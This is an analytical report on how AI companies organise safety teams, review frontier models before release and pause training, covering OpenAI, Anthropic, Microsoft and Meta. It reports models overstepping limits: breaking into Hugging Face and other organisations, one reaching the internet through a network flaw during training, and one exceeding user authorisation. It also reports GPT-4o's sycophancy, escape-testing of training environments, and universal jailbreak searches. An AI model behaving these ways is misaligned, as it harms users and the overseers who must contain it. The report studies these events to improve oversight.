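*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025 and finds progress. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts often improvised fairness tests or ran them after a public scandal. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated staff, established tests and formal policies. Some companies count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

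For one study in the review, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Interviewing the same people twice gives stronger evidence of change than comparing different groups.

But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines that left time only for superficial checks. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time and money for this work. The count combines papers from every year, so it doesn't show whether the problem is getting better or worse. It also depends heavily on what practitioners told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

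Competition could make all of this worse. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) compares four organisations that had governance frameworks, ethics initiatives and public commitments to responsible AI. It finds that their oversight structures lacked the authority to significantly change strategic decisions under pressure. Competition increased in all four cases, so the study has no organisation without rising competition to compare them with, but its findings match what ethics workers had described years earlier.

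There is much less evidence about frontier developers. The three early interview studies kept companies anonymous, so we don't know whether any participants worked at a frontier developer. Safety researchers at these companies may have more influence than the people in the early studies, because their skills are scarce and the law now requires their employers to publish safety frameworks. They may also face more pressure to release quickly, because competitors often overtake one another.

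### Inside or outside the product team

A company can put safety staff inside its product teams, like Microsoft's representatives, or in a central office. Embedded staff hear about a feature early but often depend on the manager who has to ship it. Central reviewers can object without defying their own manager, but they may have to follow dozens of teams and may not see a feature until a week before launch.

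The interviews show that early involvement helps, but not that companies should embed safety staff in product teams, because central reviewers can also start early if the process requires it. A few of Ali and colleagues' participants worked at companies where every project began with a mandatory impact assessment. If the assessment identified a sensitive use, a committee had to review and approve the project. Participants usually liked this system because it caught problems that others might have missed.

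Embedded staff also seem to depend on the teams they check. Practitioners in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or customers lost. These measures suit a new shopping feature but are a poor way to tell whether someone prevented a harm. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often had to work within schedules and budgets set by product or model developers.

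Central teams have the opposite problem, since they can't review projects that nobody tells them about. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that a small team couldn't keep auditing every product. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about responsible AI teams. Only one of the six who replied, a tiny sample, had heard of such a team at their own company.

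Even if everyone knows about the office, it may not have enough reviewers. If five reviewers can each handle four projects a month and teams send them 30, the backlog will grow by ten projects every month. Product managers will soon start avoiding the office or asking for exemptions.

*Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026) describes a similar concern among software engineers adopting AI agents. They feared that a central group of experts would lose touch with everyday engineering and that other teams would come to depend on it. They preferred central standards, with local "ambassadors" to help each team apply them. The study wasn't about safety, and an ambassador who helps colleagues use a new tool rarely has to oppose them.

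The evidence is weakest for the main advantage of central staff, that their independence leads to safer products. None of these studies compared the products that embedded and central staff had reviewed. The argument from incentives is good, because few people want to block a launch that their own manager needs, but nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

A company could combine the two designs by having safety staff work in the product team every day while a central office hires, evaluates and promotes them. The staff would need a way to raise concerns directly with someone senior to the product manager. This arrangement would cost more, and colleagues might be less open with someone who reports elsewhere, but safety staff would not have to choose between raising a concern and getting a good performance review.

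The central office can also put its checks into the tools that engineers already use. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), an assessment of semi-independent business units, found that central teams often provided templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. Local teams were more likely to use resources built into their existing development or monitoring platforms. A frontier developer could, for example, set up its release system to block an update until the safety tests have run.

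### Teams that companies closed or merged

Microsoft moved from a central team towards embedded staff in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. John Montgomery, a vice president, had told the team that senior executives were putting great pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that more of the team's work would move into product teams. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams.

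OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In July 2023, it created the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research.

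Leike gave the clearest public account of a safety leader leaving because of release pressure. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint when he left. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint about computing power was specific, and OpenAI could have answered it by publishing how much his team had received.

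In October 2024, OpenAI split up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how well the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI. In February 2026, it disbanded its Mission Alignment team and described the change as routine for a fast-moving company. In July, Heidecke left and OpenAI merged safety with research. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) describes the July changes as the latest in a long line of safety departures and team closures.

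What happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, is disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relays the newspaper's explanation that senior members had moved to other teams to work on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

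An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had disbanded its AI risk team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

Both accounts could describe much the same arrangement, with specialists in separate groups under one head of safety. The practical question is who handles a risk that involves more than one speciality, such as an agent using its hacking skills to escape a test and copy the model's weights. If the cyber group measures only hacking skill and another group studies only self-improvement, Jain or someone working for her has to combine the results.

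Some of the other departures are weaker evidence. ETV Bharat, citing the Financial Times, lists Heidecke, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and ethics chief Chloe Bakalar among those who had recently left OpenAI, but doesn't report why they left. The team closures also don't prove that OpenAI treats safety worse than its other work. A fair comparison would need to include how often the company closes product teams.

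### How to tell whether safety work has spread

The interviews support Mark Chen's case for involving OpenAI's safety engineers earlier. Computer security and privacy are also encouraging examples, because companies made checks for both a normal part of software development. Many of Ali and colleagues' participants wanted AI ethics to follow them. Both fields, however, still depend on employees who champion the work in their teams.

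A company that claims to have spread safety work across its product teams should be able to show how much staff time and computing power it spent on that work before and after the change. If it moves 30 central safety staff into ten product teams, and a year later they spend half their time building features, it has lost the equivalent of 15 full-time safety staff, even though its organisation chart may still show 30.

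The company should also record when safety staff first see each project and what happens to their recommendations. If the reorganisation has worked, safety staff should join projects earlier and change more designs, and teams should delay or cancel some releases because of their advice. A record of advice given would not be enough, because in a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

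Outsiders rarely see such records. Metcalf and colleagues noted that companies seldom talk about products they chose not to launch, so some of the best safety work may be invisible. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep a cancelled product secret, but they could still publish the number of projects that safety staff delayed or changed. An outside auditor could check that number against internal records and interview the people who objected.

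## How pre-release review works and when it has stopped a release

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the procedures they follow before releasing a powerful model. OpenAI reviews each release individually, while Anthropic relies mainly on a regular report that covers many models. In 2026 both companies stopped work, usually because something had already gone wrong during training or testing.

### A review at OpenAI

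OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 still applies while the company rewrites it. A review begins when a new or updated model could plausibly become dangerous in a way existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, vital systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also requires them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

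Staff start with automated tests. OpenAI decides in advance which score on each test suggests that a model may have reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker might get past the refusals and would have good tools. Suppose a model completes 35 of 100 hacking tasks with basic tools and 60 with better ones. If the warning score is 50, a tester who tried only the basic tools would miss the danger. OpenAI treats even a careful result as the minimum the model can do, since someone may later find a way to make it perform better.

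The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The group considers both the scores and how reliable the tests were. It needs to be able to discount a faulty test, but this discretion would also let it explain away an inconvenient score.

If a model needs new safeguards, staff describe them in a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. OpenAI might guard against misuse by monitoring conversations, checking customers' identities and training the model to refuse harmful requests. It might also restrict the model's internet access or require a person to approve risky actions, to keep the model from causing harm on its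 own.

The group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

For major releases, OpenAI publishes what it tested, the results for each kind of capability and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards, with some details removed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits OpenAI to publishing its findings with each frontier model release, so outsiders usually learn the reasons for a release once customers can already use the model. Independent testers may see the model sooner, but only if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The framework sets no minimum time for any of these steps.

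### Reviews at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic does part of its review on a schedule, through Risk Reports that its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve every three to six months. Each report covers what the models can do, how they could cause harm and what protections are in place. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a report, according to Anthropic's change log for the policy.

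One advantage of reporting on many models together is that reviewers can spot risks that build up slowly. Five small releases might each look harmless compared with the one before, but in a quarterly report reviewers can compare the fifth with the first. The disadvantage is that the report may arrive weeks after a release that should have raised concern.

The two companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap once one of its models can automate AI research. The roadmap is a public list of improvements the company plans to make in security, alignment and other areas. GovAI notes that Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious but achievable" and not as hard commitments.

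By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them, launching ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The roadmap does lead to work, but launching a research project is much easier than achieving the protection it is meant to produce.

Google DeepMind's councils don't have to approve a response plan until a model reaches a warning threshold, so a test that misses a danger could also keep the councils from learning about it. OpenAI's group receives the test results of every model its framework covers, including results well below the threshold, so it can question a reassuring result.

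### Updates and internal uses outside review

OpenAI doesn't review every model it changes. If it fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, or trains a smaller model to imitate that model, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether an unclear case needs a review but, as with incremental updates, someone has to bring the case to the group first.

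The 2025 framework also covers only some internal deployment. An AI agent that OpenAI uses only within the company needs a review if it substantially advances what AI systems can do. Before large-scale internal use, a model with High cyber capability needs protections against acting on its own. OpenAI's legal compliance framework is narrower, covering released models and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight. The safety review that OpenAI now requires before internal deployment should close much of this gap.

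Anthropic leaves less risky internal models out of its Risk Reports, so staff must judge a model's risk before they know whether they have to include it.

OpenAI's review also leaves out whole kinds of harm. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under the framework and left that risk to its other policies. A model could therefore slightly mislead or upset millions of people and still pass the review, though the focus on severe harm makes sense for a committee with limited time.

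### The GPT-4o update

Ten days after OpenAI published that framework, it released an update that caused this kind of problem. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people who were unwell or emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

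The software developer Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's disclosure that it had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT before this one. This time, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reinforcement learning. People often like answers that agree with them, so the new score weakened the training that had limited flattery.

The usual checks found little wrong. Automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

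Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. But such a rule does little during a review if no test measures whether the model follows it.

OpenAI chose good scores over a vague objection from experienced testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Ethics workers faced a similar problem when engineers asked them for an exact target. A tester who feels that something is wrong will struggle to persuade a team with a successful user trial, even though the trial may have measured the wrong thing. In this case, users approved partly because of the fault.

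OpenAI released the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night, it had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. If even a small proportion of them had harmful conversations over those three or four days, that would be a large number of people.

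OpenAI was able to roll back the model because it ran the model on its own computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody can roll back an open-source model in the same way, because people have already downloaded it. Review before release therefore matters more for these models.

In its first, brief account, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and standing instructions, strengthen the protections around honesty, and involve more users in testing. In the second, published on May 2, it also promised to change the launch process. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when a model scored well. It would give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy and let some users try updates early. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*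 (2025) summarises the lesson as testing a model's behaviour in the same way as any other safety risk.

These are sensible changes, especially letting a tester's judgement block a launch. A better sycophancy test would catch a repeat of this mistake, but the next problem may be one that nobody has thought to measure.

### Work that companies stopped in 2026

In August 2026, developers began stopping training runs as well as releases. OpenAI's tests of its unreleased Astra model showed so much improvement in hacking that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Evaluation during development worked as intended in this case, since the tests came before release and led to a decision.

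OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two causes, the Astra results and a July break-in at Hugging Face by a different OpenAI model. While the work was on hold, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and expanded its monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

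OpenAI maintained that the breach wasn't the only reason for these changes (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). That is plausible, because the Astra results would have required stronger security anyway. But the breach clearly came first, since OpenAI stopped some research work directly after it, before announcing its findings about Astra. Mia Glaese, the executive in charge of research and safety, set no end date, saying teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their training runs to meet the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

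OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers, only 27 days after it first said that it couldn't rule out Critical capability.

This sequence fits awkwardly with the 2025 framework. In it, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it allowed work on Astra to continue wherever the new security rules were met, and it classified the model while still rewriting the framework. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the new rules were the safeguards the framework called for. An outside auditor would want to know who decided they were sufficient,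 and when.

A second incident caused the September pause. On September 20, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited access to the internet. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on the company's later account. Publicity may have added to the pressure to pause, since OpenAI's agents were already in the news for getting into sensitive systems.

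OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a review stopping a release. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October, but in internal tests it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI hadn't reported any outside harm from the model and had a commercial reason to go ahead. But it made the decision within days of the September incident, when a mistake would have been especially embarrassing, so the same test results might have led to a different decision at another time.

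Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside cyber evaluations, according to its August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month before the post, it had revealed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, so these incidents are the most likely cause. Anthropic later delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. It described this decision as independent of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

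| What the company stopped | Main cause | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work that missed new security rules (August) | Tests during development | Work could resume as it met the rules; limited release began on September 3 |
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release (August) | The July breach and the Astra tests | Resumed after two weeks; the largest run restarted on August 28 |
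| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments (summer) | Probably its own models' break-ins | The pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet during training | Resumed after 11 days |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Internal tests before release | OpenAI still cited it in November as a model it had held back |
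| Anthropic: pretraining of new frontier models (autumn) | Not an incident, according to Anthropic | A six-week delay |

Test results contributed to three of these six decisions, but only one decision withheld a finished model from the public. No company reported stopping on a regulator's orders. There may have been other cases that never became public, such as a team fixing a problem and releasing a week late.

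OpenAI used the September pause and the following weeks to rebuild its training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving training and evaluation offline and using OpenAI's strongest models to look for ways out. The models tried to escape from isolated virtual computers, find new routes to the internet and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. This kind of review tests the training environment as well as the model, and the 2025 framework did much less to require testing the environment.

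By November 18, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases.

### Going ahead because a competitor has

Stopping a release puts a developer at a disadvantage if competitors continue. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

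The argument for this clause is that a safeguard may achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a free model already gives detailed instructions for a cyberattack, blocking a similar answer in ChatGPT mainly inconveniences honest users. The conditions are also useful, particularly the duty to announce the change, which gives critics something to examine.

The requirement to stay more protective could still allow a large drop in standards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60 and still be more protective. It would have to argue that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, but OpenAI itself makes that judgement. If the competitor has a similar clause, it can treat OpenAI's lower figure as the new baseline.

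In ordinary reviews, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a public announcement of that judgement, so a competitor's weak safeguards could influence a release without anyone outside the company learning of it.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

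The argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. It would lose revenue, researchers and influence over the rules, and the dangerous technology would still arrive at about the same time. A promise that the company would probably break under pressure also misleads the people who rely on it. Anthropic's newer policy has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry, which lets the company argue for a higher standard than it will follow alone.

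In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. For example, a researcher might have joined Anthropic instead of a competitor because of the pledge. He says the new policy's basic principle is flexibility, but he expects the document to have some influence on what Anthropic does.

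His objection is strong because the pledge was most valuable in the situation where Anthropic has now withdrawn it. A company far ahead of its competitors can pause without losing much, so it hardly needs a pledge. At the recent pace of releases, few companies can claim a significant lead for long. Anthropic requires extra approval from its board and the Trust when its case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. This offers some protection, though both bodies could still approve going ahead.

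The pauses later in 2026 weaken the prediction that competition would prevent any company from stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed important work while competitors were free to continue, but the longest delay with a stated length was six weeks. Nobody has yet tested whether either company would accept a delay of six months.

OpenAI has since complained that pausing alone is difficult. *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published in late November, describes the September pause as coming at "a real competitive cost". It also says OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This raises doubts about OpenAI's competitor clause, because if the company can't tell what safeguards others use, it will find it hard to confirm rigorously that theirs are worse.

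The company proposes shared standards that would require each developer to show it had sufficient safeguards before developing models beyond an agreed level of capability. A careful developer would then lose less by waiting, because its competitors would have to meet the same standards.

OpenAI proposes to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, the standards would face the same competitive pressure as Anthropic's old pledge.

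### Reviewing a training run before it continues

On September 28, eight days after its model reached the internet, OpenAI proposed reviewing models much earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

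A safety case starts with a claim and breaks it into parts that someone can check. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model can't harm anyone outside the company. The developer would have to show that the model has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and that staff could stop the run in time. Each of these claims needs evidence, such as the results of a simulated escape. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the evidence, everyone can see which part of the argument it weakens.

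This requires the team that wants to continue to show that continuing is safe, whereas in the interview studies the burden of proof fell on ethics workers.

OpenAI's guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. Developers should avoid rewarding it for cheating on its tasks. They should track whether it recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit beyond which the run can't proceed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they should keep records of its actions that nobody can alter. They should also use versions of the model from the current run to attack their own security, after checking that this is safe. This helps because a newer model may be able to escape a training environment that contained last month's.

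The proposal would also give reviewers more power than OpenAI's existing committee has. Several senior executives would examine each safety case, and any one could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. They might include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The executives in charge of the run would answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Their performance reviews would take this into account, which is the kind of incentive ethics workers had requested for years.

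All the suggested reviewers work for the company, and most are responsible for research progress. Several vetoes offer less protection if everyone who holds one wants the run to finish. Giving a veto to someone outside research, or to the board's safety committee, would strengthen the arrangement.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Engineers can usually explain how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, but nobody can explain a large AI model in the same detail. The model may also gain new abilities during a training run. A safety case for training would therefore need updating during the run, and work would stop at fixed points until reviewers had approved the new version.

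The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so pretraining and deployment need separate checks. By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes.

The September incident shows how such a case could fail. Before September 20, a safety case for that training run would probably have cited the network's isolation as evidence that the model couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI hadn't noticed a mistake in the isolation, so reviewers who read only the document could have approved the run in good faith. To find the mistake, they would have needed someone to test the isolation by attacking the network before the run was approved.

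## Fitting review into short release cycles

Finding a hidden mistake like the one in OpenAI's network takes time, and testers have been getting less of it. GPT-4o, built in 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Its leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before the tests began.

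A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been long enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible plan because leaders could keep their launch date without releasing a model that had failed. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

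Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testing periods had become much shorter. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate the newer o3. People involved described the tests as less thorough, and a former employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the finished model.

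OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum testing time.

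Automation can speed up some parts of review. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. Spread across 10,000 chips, that search would take about three days. But more chips don't shorten a laboratory study, or the time an expert needs to make sense of an odd result and design a new test for it.

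OpenAI has also published safety documents late. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool in February 2025 before publishing the safety report. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A similar delay for a new frontier model could now violate California's SB 53.

### How long outside evaluators get

The EU's Code of Practice gives outside evaluators at least 20 business days (about four weeks) for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators had only one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before release.

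The evidence for 2026 is less precise. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. They didn't name the models. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) lists the versions and information OpenAI provided but not how long the evaluation lasted.

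With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that failed in that time. For example, if the software connecting a model to a hacking exercise breaks on the third day of a five-day evaluation, the evaluators may have to report a low score without knowing whether the model or the software was at fault.

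Evaluators also need time to check the developer's fixes, so a review schedule shouldn't end with the first set of results. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version of the safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

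Longer access means the developer's staff must spend more time supporting evaluators, and it may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test a different version from the one customers receive. Evaluators have little power to insist on more time because developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

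### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose a company finishes an update every 14 days and a full review takes 30 days (both numbers are invented). If every update gets a full review, about two will be in review at any time (30 ÷ 14 ≈ 2.1).

A single team handling one 30-day review at a time couldn't keep up. Over 420 days, the company would finish 30 updates and the team would review only 14. Two teams would slowly fall behind, because together they would complete a review every 15 days while the company finished an update every 14. Three teams could keep up, and although each update would reach customers 30 days late, a new one would still appear every 14 days.

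Now suppose only one update in ten needs a full review. One of these would arrive every 140 days on average, so a single team would be busy about a fifth of the time. Sorting updates by risk is therefore very attractive, provided the company sorts them correctly.

Suppose staff sort 100 updates, ten of which are dangerous enough to need a full review. They recognise eight of the ten dangerous updates and 81 of the 90 harmless ones.

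| Update | Full review | Quick check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The nine harmless updates in full review waste reviewers' time, but the two dangerous ones in the quick check may reach the public. A company that made one update every 14 days would release a dangerous update after only a quick check about once every two years. With the same error rate, a company that made one update a day would do so every 50 days.

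Because the team has spare time, the company could partly solve this by telling staff to send anything doubtful to full review. If staff then caught nine of the ten dangerous updates but also sent 30 harmless ones, the team would have 39 reviews to do in 1,400 days, or one every 36 days, and could still keep up. A company that sends only one update in ten to full review may be saving time unnecessarily.

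### Deciding which changes get a full review

Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of outside access, which a company could also use to decide how deeply to review each release. For a minor update, evaluators might send the model questions, read its answers and see some basic information about it. For a significant jump in capability, they could also see the probabilities behind its answers and retrain it on their own data. For a step change, they would have full access to its internal workings. Evaluators need more time to use deeper access, so reviews should be longer when access is deeper.

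Someone still has to decide which updates are minor. The UK institute, AISI, describes events that could trigger new tests. One is a model performing better than any earlier model on general tests, even during training. Another is a significant change to the system, such as connecting the model to web search, letting it consider longer documents or allowing customers to retrain it. These triggers are useful because staff can recognise most of them without judging how dangerous the update is.

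AISI also lists outside developments that let users do more with a model that hasn't changed. For example, someone might publish software that helps an old model work through long hacking tasks. A company that reviews only its own changes would miss the new danger. Someone needs to watch for these developments and have the authority to reopen an earlier review.

Sorting by capability works best for dangers that grow with capability, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It can miss a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy when an update doesn't make the model more capable.

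A company can also save time by reviewing a family of related models together. It fully reviews the most capable version, then compares each later version with that one. This can catch dangers that the whole family shares, such as knowledge of pathogens from pretraining. The comparison has to be with the fully reviewed version, rather than the previous update, because small changes can add up. If the reviewed version scored 40 on a hacking test with a limit of 50, and each update added three points, the fourth update would score 52 even though no update differed much from the one before it.

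Family review is less likely to catch faults specific to one version. A new tool or scoring method can cause problems that other versions in the family never had, so each version still needs some tests of its own.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has applied this kind of sorting to its social media products on a large scale. Human reviewers used to have to assess and approve new features for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook before they went out to billions of users. In 2025, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

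Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an instant decision. The system lists the project's risks and the requirements the team must meet, and the team itself confirms before launch that it has met those requirements. Human review is no longer the default, but people still review some projects, including those that involve new risks.

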